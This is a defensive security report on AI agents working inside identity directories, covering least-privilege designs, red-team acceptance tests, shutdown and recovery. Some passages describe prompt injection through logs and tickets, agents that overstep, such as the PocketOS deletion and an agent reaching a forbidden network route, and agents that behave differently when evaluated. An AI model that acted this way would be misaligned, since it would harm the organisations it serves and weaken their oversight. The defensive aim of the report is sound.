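The controls described so far either keep agents out of identity systems or let through only a few checked requests. Yet several companies sell agents that work inside those systems to review people's access, reset passwords, adjust sign-in rules and respond to attacks. Six security agencies advised in May 2026 that agents should do only low-risk tasks, which would rule out much of this work.

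Microsoft lists four agents for Entra, two of them still in preview. The Access Review Agent recommends whether people should keep their access. The Conditional Access Optimization Agent looks for gaps in Conditional Access policies, which set conditions for signing in, such as a second check on a phone. The Identity Risk Management Agent investigates accounts that an intruder may have taken over and suggests what to do. The Application Lifecycle Management Agent finds unmanaged or risky applications, and its role lets it create and disable applications.

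### The case for each side

Vendors' main argument for letting agents administer identity systems is speed. Microsoft says human-only workflows can't keep up with attackers who use AI. The five-minute key-vault theft by an ARTEX agent partly supports this, since few on-call analysts could have acted in that time.

Neglected permissions may be a better argument than speed for letting agents administer identity systems. Directories accumulate rights that nobody needs, because checking thousands of permissions is dull and easy to put off. Any of those rights may be part of a control path that an attacker's agent could find. An organisation that stops its own agents from looking for unneeded rights will probably leave them in place longer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of the six agencies, suggests using AI to find excessive permissions and orphaned accounts in guidance published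 on 27 May.

The argument against letting agents administer identity systems is that mistakes in a directory are unusually harmful. A bad sign-in policy, for instance, can lock out the administrators who would have to fix it. Identity agents also read text that outsiders can write. A sign-in log may record details supplied by whoever tried to sign in, so an attacker without an account might still be able to pass instructions to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to guard against prompt injection when they feed logs to AI systems.

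Microsoft's head of security, Hayete Gallot, said in October that frontier models "cannot be trusted", according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. In the same announcement, Microsoft offered agents that respond to threats at machine speed, within limits set by the customer's security team. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that automated responses can start when an incident meets the customer's conditions, but a person must approve high-impact actions.

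### Microsoft's trial with 162 administrators

Three Microsoft employees tested the Conditional Access agent in a randomised trial with 162 freelancers who had experience in identity management, 129 of them more than three years (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*). They gave 79 of the freelancers the agent's suggestions, and the other 83 worked without it. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools.

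The participants worked in a read-only simulated directory for a small organisation. They had to find two overlapping policies to merge, identify which recommended policies were missing, plan how to phase in a new policy, and find new users the existing policies didn't cover.

Participants without the agent had an average total score of 1.80 out of 4, and those with it averaged 2.66, which is 48% higher. Those without the agent took about 62 minutes and those with it took about 40, or 35% less time. Bono and colleagues then estimated how long the group without the agent would have needed to match the other group's accuracy, which raised the estimated time saved to the 43% that Microsoft advertises.

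A third figure measures how well people found missing policies. With AI, their average F1 score in the trial rose from 0.15 to 0.46, which Bono and colleagues give as a 204% improvement. The F1 score combines the share of missing policies a person found with the share of their answers that were right, and a perfect score is 1. ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features* reports Microsoft's claim that AI helped teams spot over 200% more missing policies, but the trial's increase was in the F1 score, not the number of policies found.

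An F1 score can rise without anyone finding more of the missing policies. Suppose ten policies are missing and an administrator names 20, of which four are correct. Her score is 0.27. If she drops the 16 wrong answers, it rises to 0.57, although she has still found only four. The score of 0.46 with the agent's help is still low for a task on which the directory's safety may depend.

Random assignment makes this trial better evidence than most vendors offer. But Microsoft sells the agent, the directory was a simulation, and a language model graded one of the four tasks. The comparison group also had no non-AI tool built for the tasks. A short database query could probably find new users not covered by any policy, so the trial can't show that this work needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate advises buyers to ask vendors what their AI improves over existing methods, and to test it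 in their own environment.

People also gave all the final answers, and nobody tried to hijack the agent. The results therefore support using an agent as an adviser, but they provide no evidence on whether it can safely change policies itself.

In ordinary use, Microsoft's agent scans the directory daily. It can create new policies only in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have done without enforcing it. An administrator must approve changes to existing policies.

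Customers can also connect the agent to ServiceNow, a system for managing IT changes. The agent can then make a change once someone approves the request there. Before turning this on, a customer should find out whether Entra checks for the approval or relies on the agent to wait for it.

Microsoft also advises against setting up the agent from an account that gets its administrator role only when needed, because the agent may then fail to sign in. That advice conflicts with just-in-time access. To make some suggestions, the agent must run either as a Global Administrator or with two lesser roles, and customers who want those suggestions should choose the lesser roles.

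### What Semperis asked

Semperis' *The State of Identity Security in the AI Era* draws on a survey of 1,100 organisations in eight countries, which the research firm Censuswide conducted in early 2026. Semperis sells protection and recovery for identity systems, so it benefits if companies worry about losing control of them.

The most quoted result is that only 32% were confident of recovering from a breach involving an agent. The question was whether respondents were "very confident" that they could "fully regain control of" their identity infrastructure if an AI agent "exposes admin credentials to an attacker", so many of the other 68% may have been fairly confident. The survey didn't include the same question about credentials exposed by a person, so it can't show that agents make recovery harder. Weinert, of Semperis, thinks many organisations are far too optimistic about recovery. If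 so, the share that could fully recover may be even lower than 32%.

In response to another question, 29% of organisations said they already used agents to handle security-related help-desk tickets, such as those for password resets and VPN access, and 64% expected to within a year. Sivesind (2026) adds these figures together and concludes that 93% of enterprises will soon "entrust their keys to autonomous software". But an agent can handle a ticket by sorting it or explaining a procedure, so the survey doesn't show how many organisations let agents carry out resets.

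### Australia's advice on agents in cyber defence

On 24 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published fairly favourable advice on agents. It said they could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI. It recommended starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy and privileges only as confidence in them grows. It also advised having people approve high-impact actions and making sure they can reverse what agents do.

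The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), published on 6 July, is more specific about internet-facing services, where it recommends that automated responses to incidents be "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". The directorate's May guidance sets the same three conditions for anything AI does on its own in cyber security. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), joint guidance published in August, covers the same subject in much the same words.

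The two sides are therefore closer than the May warning suggests. Both want agents to look for problems and people to approve serious changes. They still have to settle which changes count as serious, and whether the agent's own account should have permission to make them.

### Four ways to remove stale administrator rights

Suppose a company has 60 accounts with administrator rights and wants to remove those rights from any account that hasn't used them for 90 days. Sixteen accounts qualify, but two of them are emergency accounts, kept for when no other administrator can sign in. Even with no attacker involved, an agent that followed the rule literally would remove the emergency accounts' rights too.

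| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent could do | Work that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads an exported copy and reports | Leave accounts off the list, or leak the copy if it has a way to send it | Access audits, searches for missing policies |
| Agent drafts a change that a person applies | Get a harmful change past the reviewer | Removing rights, changing policies, retiring applications |
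| Agent triggers one fixed, reversible operation | Misuse that operation, up to its limit | Containing a suspected attack |
| Agent holds an administrator role | Take over the directory | None |

To report unused rights, the agent needs little more than each account's name, owner, role and date of last use. An intruder who controls an old administrator account will want it left out of the report, and might write a note in its description field to persuade the agent to omit it. A short script can help catch this by counting the unused rights in the same data. If the script finds 16 and the agent lists only 15, someone should check the difference. The agent is more useful for working out why each right exists and whom to ask about it.

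Live access gives more current answers but exposes more of the directory. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, Delinea offers a server that lets AI assistants query people's access but not change it.

If an agent drafts a change as a script and an administrator runs it, the script runs with her authority, and one hidden line could create a new administrator. A form that accepts only "remove this role from this account" would prevent that. The form should also reject changes to emergency accounts, because a reviewer may not notice them among the others. Microsoft's Access Review Agent similarly saves a recommendation under its own identity, but the final decision uses the reviewer's identity, so the agent doesn't need permission to remove anyone's access.

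A fixed operation, such as suspending unused administrator rights, needs a broker that carries it out at the agent's request. The agent names one account, and the broker checks for itself that nobody has used the account's administrator rights for 90 days. The broker refuses emergency accounts, suspends rights for no more than five accounts a day and saves the old settings. The agent shouldn't hold the credential for this, because the Active Directory permission that allows removing people from a group also allows adding them.

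Only a person should be able to reverse the suspension. Reversing it restores an account's administrator rights, and a hijacked agent could do that for an account the attacker controls.

The company doesn't need to build such an operation for this job, because it is enough for the agent to draft the changes. An administrator could review and apply the 14 correct removals in 28 minutes, at two minutes each, and waiting a day would make little difference.

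An agent with a full administrator role could give an attacker's account the same role, add credentials to applications and remove every other administrator. Someone who stole the agent's credential could do all this without hijacking the agent. Entra limits agents' roles, but a company can still give an agent full administrator powers by running it in an administrator's session.

The best argument for giving an agent full privileges over an identity system is that it could improvise against an attack nobody had planned for. In uncertain cases, the Australian Signals Directorate would have AI propose a response for people to review. Waiting for review takes time, so some attacks will probably get further. But an attacker who hijacked a fully privileged agent could also improvise, and the company might have to rebuild its directory afterwards.

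### Where machine speed helps

Containing an attack is more urgent than removing old access rights. Microsoft's security tools already include fixed operations that disable an account or end its sessions. Disabling an account keeps its data, and an administrator can enable it again. For Okta accounts, the same tools can deactivate an account permanently, which an agent shouldn't be able to do.

Suppose an agent can disable a suspicious employee account within one minute, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to respond. If there are ten alerts a week and nine are false, the agent will wrongly lock out nine people. If the analyst restores each account after 20 minutes, the company loses three hours of work a week. Many companies would accept that to stop the one real intruder 19 minutes sooner. But disabling an application's account could stop a service that customers rely on, so the company should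 decide in advance which application accounts the agent may disable.

An attacker could also hijack the agent to disable the security team's accounts during an intrusion. The broker therefore has to exempt the emergency accounts from this operation too, and limit how many accounts the agent can disable in an hour. As with stale rights, the agent shouldn't be able to undo the change, because re-enabling an account could let an intruder back in.

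### Help-desk password resets

A password reset isn't fully reversible, even though it looks like another small, fixed operation. Suppose a man calls the help desk, claims to be an employee who has lost her phone, and persuades an agent to give him a temporary password. Another reset an hour later can shut him out of her account, but he keeps any emails he has copied.

An attacker who pretends to be locked out of an account needs only a convincing lie, not prompt injection, to fool the agent. The agent can't ask him to sign in normally, because a genuine caller who was locked out couldn't do so either. Microsoft warns that attackers already use AI to impersonate people, join calls, request IT support and reset passwords.

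Help desk staff make the same mistake. An agent that follows the full procedure every time might do better than a clerk with a long queue. But a story that fools one agent may fool every copy of that agent, and an attacker can try the story on many accounts.

A help-desk agent is safer if it does not decide who the caller is. It can explain the procedure and direct the caller to a self-service page, where the identity provider verifies the caller using a method the employee registered earlier. The agent never sets or sees a password. For account recovery, Microsoft recommends checking a government-issued ID and using biometrics to match it to the person.

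The help desk sometimes resets a password because someone may have stolen it. Microsoft says an administrator can secure such an account immediately by generating a temporary password, but this works only if the password reaches the right person. Attic Security describes a reset that gives nobody a temporary password. The employee can't sign in until they regain access, normally through self-service. A hijacked agent that could trigger this reset could lock employees out, but it would have no password to give an attacker.

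This protection fails if the agent can also change an employee's recovery phone number or register a new security key, because an impostor could then complete the self-service check. The agent should have neither permission. Requests involving administrators or payroll staff should go to a person, who can insist on seeing the employee face to face.

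## Testing the boundary, cutting off an agent and recovering

A help-desk agent that should never change recovery phone numbers may still have permission to do so, because someone missed a setting or another team later changed it. An organisation can find such mistakes by trying the actions its design forbids. It also has to prepare to respond within minutes when the boundary fails.

### Four acceptance tests

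The organisation should run these tests before an agent starts work, beginning with the cheapest and most conclusive.

First, a tester opens a command line in the agent's own environment and tries to connect to every protected system, then repeats this from a tool sandbox. Testing from an administrator's laptop would not show what the agent can reach, because the laptop has different routes. With 30 protected systems and 10 ports on each, testing from both zones takes 600 connection attempts, which a script can make in minutes. The script should also try the metadata service, an unlisted website and an outside name lookup. A test of web traffic alone would have missed the route OpenAI's agent found on 20 September. Since a connection also fails when the target is down, the tester should repeat each attempt from a machine that the rules permit.

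Second, the tester tries each of the agent's credentials, including any found by searching the agent's machine, on each protected system. The tester has to do this from a machine that can reach those systems, or the firewall will block the attempt and hide a faulty permission.

Third, the organisation repeats the control-path procedure after every change to a permission, group, trust or pipeline. It should also run the procedure nightly, because people forget to report changes.

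A red team, a group that attacks the system with its owner's permission, runs the last test. The team plants harmless instructions wherever outsiders can write. For example, it might write a support ticket asking the agent to look up an invented customer and put a code word in its reply. The team then records whether the model followed the instructions and whether the broker blocked the request.

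The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The red team should therefore also replace the model with a short script that sends each forbidden request through the agent's tools. The script behaves like a fully hijacked agent every time, so the result doesn't depend on how the model happens to respond or whether it detects the test.

| Test | Pass condition | What a pass does not prove |
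|---|---|---|
| Forbidden connections | Every attempt fails and appears in the firewall's log; the same attempt works from a permitted machine | That the list of protected systems is complete, or that permitted connections are safe |
| Credentials | Every protected system refuses every credential and logs the refusal | That no other credential is within the agent's reach |
| Control paths | No chain leads from the agent to the starting set | That the mapping tool covers every kind of control, such as a job title that adds someone to a group |
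| Planted instructions | No forbidden request succeeds, whether the model or the script sends it | That other wordings would fail, or that nobody can misuse a permitted request |

Even if none of 300 independent attempts succeeds in the last test, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and attackers will search for wordings the red team didn't try.

### Alerts on directory changes

Intruders who get into a directory often change something so that they can come back. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that Storm-0940, the group behind the ConnectWise attack, does this by adding credentials to existing applications. Most companies make few changes of this kind, so an alert on each one is practical. The alerts should cover:

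- a new password, key or certificate on an application, or a new rule that trusts an outside token issuer
- a new holder of a privileged role, or a new member of a privileged group
- a new sign-in method on a person's account, which Microsoft (2026) has seen intruders add before collecting files and email
- a change to a sign-in policy, a firewall rule or the settings that control logging.

Failed attempts should trigger alerts too. Microsoft (2026) describes a group called Storm-2949 that tried to add credentials to a service principal but lacked the permission. The group kept exploring and took over three more user accounts, so an alert on the failed attempt could have warned defenders earlier.

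The alerts have to come from the log of changes, because a nightly comparison of settings would miss a change that an intruder reverses the same day. @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026) reports that Storm-2949 changed a database server's firewall rules to let itself in, took data and then deleted the rules.

Sign-ins by programs are easy to overlook because Entra logs them separately from sign-ins by people. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that the attackers used the stolen credential to sign in from a commercial hosting company, whereas the genuine application ran from Microsoft's cloud. That difference was visible in the log of program sign-ins.

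Weinert recommends reversing a suspicious change automatically and then asking a person whether they meant to make it. This works well for a new credential on an application, because the reversal delays an honest administrator by only a few minutes but stops an intruder from using the credential to get back in. It could do harm during an outage, when an administrator may need to change a sign-in policy to let colleagues in. The program that reverses changes also needs permission to modify the directory, so it belongs in Tier 0 and should follow fixed rules rather than use a model.

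### Decoys and protected logs

A decoy is an account, credential or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A company might create a service account called "backup-admin" with no permissions and a long random password, leave a fake cloud key in a configuration file, and add an invented patient to the health records. Any attempt to use one of these decoys triggers an alert.

Decoys are useful against agents because agents search widely and try what they find. According to @IT, Microsoft found that decoys reduced ARTEX's attack traffic and produced accurate alerts. The techniques included tarpits, which answer requests very slowly, and false evidence of success that makes an agent stop. @IT gives no figures, and a tool built for stealth may avoid some of these traps.

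A decoy can also reveal that the company's own agent is overstepping, but it doesn't block anything. The agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to delete a volume once it used the real token, so an alert from a fake token beside it would probably have come too late. Some legitimate programs will also trigger decoys. A backup job reads every patient record, including the invented one, so the company has to exempt that job by name.

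Investigators need logs that the agent can't alter. The firewall, brokers, directory and data stores should write the main record and send each entry to a separate cloud account, where no agent can edit or delete it. A hijacked agent could fill its own activity log with false entries, so the company should keep that log separate from the main record. It also needs an alert for when log entries stop arriving, because an intruder who switches off logging leaves no other sign in the logs.

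Even good logs have gaps. Huntress found no sign that anyone had opened email or files in the one customer environment it examined in detail after the ConnectWise attack. But it cautioned that Microsoft doesn't record some of the ways applications read data.

### Why revocation cannot wait for expiry

In the key-vault theft, an ARTEX agent took data five minutes after it began searching for secrets. Suppose an attacker can take data five minutes after sign-in and a token lasts 60 minutes. If the security team blocks new sign-ins and waits for the token to expire, the attacker can keep using it for up to 55 minutes after the first theft.

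More generally, if L is the token's lifetime and R is the time from sign-in until revocation takes effect, both in minutes, the further use is:

max(0, min(L, R) − 5)

| Response | Further use after the first theft |
|---|---|
| Wait for a 60-minute token to expire | 55 minutes |
| An analyst revokes it 23 minutes after sign-in | 18 minutes |
| Wait for a 10-minute token to expire | 5 minutes |
| A fixed rule revokes it 3 minutes after sign-in | None |

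The second row allows two minutes for the alert, 20 for the analyst to respond and one to revoke the token. Using a fixed rule to revoke the token avoids most of that delay, and someone can review the decision afterwards.

Short-lived tokens help only if the attacker can't get more of them. Someone who has stolen an application's secret can request a new token whenever the old one expires, so L has no practical limit.

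Revoking a token can also fail to cut off an agent, because many systems verify the token's signature and expiry time themselves without checking with the identity provider whether the token has been revoked. The system that receives the token, or a broker in front of it, then has to block the agent by name. With a broker, this requires one new rule, which takes effect on the agent's next request.

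### The shutdown sequence

The company should write this sequence down and give the on-call staff permission to carry it out without waiting for a manager:

1. Stop the process. Pause every running copy of the agent, along with its sub-agents and any scheduler that would restart them. Cut the sandbox's network connections but keep its disk and memory for investigators.
2. End sessions. Close the agent's browser logins, remote command lines and database connections. An open database connection can keep working after someone changes the password.
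3. Revoke tokens. Disable the agent's account so that it can't obtain new ones, withdraw those it has, and tell brokers and protected systems to refuse it. Include tokens that name both the agent and a user.
4. Rotate secrets. Replace every password and key the agent could read, whether or not the logs show that it used them.
5. Search for anything created meanwhile. Look for new accounts, credentials, role grants, application owners, trusted token issuers and mailbox-forwarding rules.

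The first step, stopping the process, does little against an attacker's agent, which runs on the attacker's own machines, so the team should go straight to the second. It isn't enough for a hijacked agent either, because whoever hijacked it may already have a copy of its token. The last step is still necessary for an agent that merely overstepped, since it may have created an account to finish its task.

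The fourth step has to follow the third quickly. If the team revokes a token but leaves both the account and its secret working, the attacker can get another token within seconds. Disabling the account prevents this while staff replace the secrets.

Fixing the fault that exposed a secret doesn't make the secret safe again. Microsoft repaired a flaw in one of its cloud services on 19 November 2026, but ConnectWise still replaced its customers' keys for two interfaces because the repair didn't cancel keys that might already have leaked (ConnectWise, *Latest Advisories*, 2026). ConnectWise had found no sign that anyone had misused the keys.

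The search has to cover the period before the first alert. After the ConnectWise attack, customers had to check sign-ins from at least 13 October and possibly from 1 October, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. Each suspicious account the team finds may have created others, so the team should repeat the search for each one until it finds no more.

### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise sells software to IT firms that run smaller companies' systems. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' email, files and chats from Microsoft 365. To do this, it had a service principal in each customer's tenant, with broad permission to read and write data. One stolen credential worked in every tenant that had approved the application.

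Microsoft reported that the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants but, according to The Vanguard USA, didn't say how many were compromised. Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to 162 tenants. It also found nearly 1,000 tenants with related sign-in attempts, more than 300 of them successful, but hasn't established that the same operator made them. A successful sign-in doesn't prove that the intruder took any data.

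The main sweep that Huntress observed ran from 06:13 to 08:34 UTC on 15 October. ConnectWise disabled seven of its application identities at 07:00 on 17 October, almost 49 hours after the sweep began. This stopped new sign-ins through those applications, but ConnectWise warned that disabling them "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant". Tokens issued before then could also remain usable until they expired.

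Those warnings mattered at the organisation where one ConnectWise application had made itself a Global Administrator. Within about five minutes, it added credentials to two other trusted applications, one of them Huntress's. Disconnecting ConnectWise left both credentials in place. Huntress says it later found and removed the rogue credential on its own application, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

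ConnectWise couldn't see into its customers' tenants, so each customer, or the IT firm acting for it, had to search its own tenant for such credentials. ConnectWise cautioned that a search that finds nothing can't rule out activity that the logs didn't capture. Huntress advised customers to disable the affected applications rather than delete them, which keeps their settings available for the investigation.

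Cutting off the supplier also stopped the backups. ConnectWise suspended the service on 17 October and began restoring it on 28 October. For those 11 days, customers couldn't make new backups or restore data from old ones. ConnectWise finished restoring the service on 19 November, but each customer still had to approve a new application and check that its backups were running. The new application uses federated identity and stores no secret for these connections. ConnectWise found no sign that anyone had accessed the stored backups.

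A similar attack was already known by May 2025. CISA, the US cyber security agency, warned in its *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault's SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) that intruders may have taken secrets held by another Microsoft 365 backup supplier and used them to enter customers' environments. Backup suppliers need access to nearly everything, so customers should include them in the control-path procedure and keep a second copy of vital data where the supplier can't reach it.

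Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem*, an opinion piece, proposes that buyers rehearse such a disconnection. They would list what each supplier's application can reach, disconnect it and test whether any access remains, then check that they can safely restore the service with only the permissions it needs. This is a sensible exercise, and a buyer can do much of it alone by disabling the application in its own tenant. A tester can plant a harmless credential on another application beforehand and see whether the team finds it.

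### Seven minutes of deletions

Microsoft investigated Storm-3168, a group also known as JadePuffer, after the group destroyed much of an organisation's Azure environment. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*, the group used two compromised service principals. It used the first to explore the environment for about 15.5 hours, completing more than 300 operations. With the second, it attempted more than 150 operations in 35 minutes to destroy resources or collect credentials. During the main destructive sequence, which took about seven minutes, the group made over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts and deleted most of the accounts it targeted.

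A ten-minute token would have lasted through the whole sequence. Revoking one token might not have stopped it either, because the deletions used four different tokens. Defenders would have had a much better chance of stopping it during the 15.5 hours of exploration, if anyone had been watching for a program that suddenly listed everything it could access.

Microsoft concluded from the timing and overlapping tokens that the attack was automated. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* makes the stronger claim that AI agents ran it. This is plausible because the security company Sysdig had earlier found signs of a language model in the group's work, but an ordinary script could also send 100 deletion requests in seven minutes.

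Resource locks and deletion protection blocked some deletions. A resource lock prevents a resource from being deleted, whatever other permissions the caller has, until someone removes the lock. Attempts to delete SQL databases also failed, but only because the attacker mistakenly used an unsupported version of Azure's programming interface.

Locks also need protection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that another group, Storm-0501, tried to remove locks and other safeguards while deleting snapshots and backups. No agent should have permission to remove a lock, and the security team should get an alert whenever anyone removes one. Panther, which sells security monitoring, treats the removal of a lock as a critical sign of a coming ransomware attack.

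A lock on a storage account also doesn't stop someone with the account's access key from deleting the files inside it, and Storm-3168 collected such keys. The files need separate protection. Microsoft (2025) lists three options for Azure: immutability settings block changes and deletions, soft delete keeps deleted files for a time, and versioning keeps earlier copies of overwritten files.

An employee of the victim had posted one service principal's secret in a public GitHub issue. Someone later edited the message, but anyone could still read the secret in the edit history. Microsoft couldn't confirm that the attackers got it there. It recommends treating any secret exposed this way as stolen, replacing it at once and checking how it has been used.

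### Restoring a directory

An organisation that loses its directory also loses the way its staff sign in to repair it. Weinert therefore advises keeping recovery tools and the team's communications independent of the directory. In practice, this means a separate messaging service, printed instructions and emergency passwords in a safe. He also recommends dedicated backups of the identity system that nobody can alter. His company sells recovery products, but following this advice doesn't require buying them.

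For Active Directory, the recovery goes roughly like this:

1. Disconnect the surviving domain controllers, so that they can't copy the intruder's changes to the restored one.
2. Choose a backup from before the intrusion and restore one domain controller for each domain on an isolated network.
3. Reset the passwords of administrators and service accounts, and reset the KRBTGT password twice, because the directory still accepts tickets made with the previous one.
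4. Repeat the control-path procedure on the restored directory and remove any route that shouldn't exist.
5. Install new domain controllers and let them copy the restored data.
6. Reconnect applications in stages, with agents last.

Choosing which backup to restore is the hardest part. Yesterday's backup may contain the intruder's account, while one from three months ago lacks the employees and permission changes added since. A company that keeps backups of several ages can restore an older one and add back the changes it can verify. If the intruder copied the domain's permanent backup keys, the company needs a new domain instead.

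A company can save a daily export of its cloud directory's roles, applications, policies and group memberships, then compare a damaged directory with the export and put the settings back. It can't restore the servers behind the directory, because the provider runs them. The export won't contain the applications' secrets, so each application will need a new secret.

Weinert allows an agent to start a recovery but wants fixed, thoroughly checked software to carry it out. A person should have to approve even the start, since a hijacked agent could restore an account that the company had deleted.

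### Restoring a data store

Backups have to be outside every agent's authority. They belong in a separate cloud account with its own administrators, and no agent, pipeline or broker should hold a credential for that account. The backup system should read from the live store without giving the live store permission to delete old copies. PocketOS kept its recent backups in the volume they were meant to protect, so one request deleted both.

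Deletion protection also has a time limit. According to Panther, Azure keeps deleted backups in its backup vaults for 14 days by default, and deleted key vaults and keys under purge protection for 7 to 90 days. If an attacker deletes the backups unnoticed and waits 15 days before deleting the live data, the default period will have passed and the backups will be gone. An alert on deleted backups gives the company time to recover them.

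Restoring a backup also loses every change made after it. Suppose a company copies its orders database at 02:00 each night, an agent starts corrupting orders at 10:00, and staff notice at 16:00. Restoring the 02:00 copy loses 14 hours of orders, including eight hours from before the corruption began. If the company also keeps the database's transaction log, which records each change in sequence, it can replay the changes up to 09:59 and lose only six hours. Staff can then recover some of the orders from those six hours using payment records and confirmation emails.

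The company should restore into a new database and leave the damaged one for investigators. Before anyone uses the restored copy, staff should compare its record counts and totals with an independent source, such as the bank's list of payments. The company should practise this at least once a year with a full-sized copy, because a restoration that takes ten minutes on a small test database may take two days on the real one.

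After the data is restored, the agent needs new credentials and has to pass the four acceptance tests again. If a customer's message hijacked the agent, someone also has to remove that message from the restored records, or the agent may read and follow it again.
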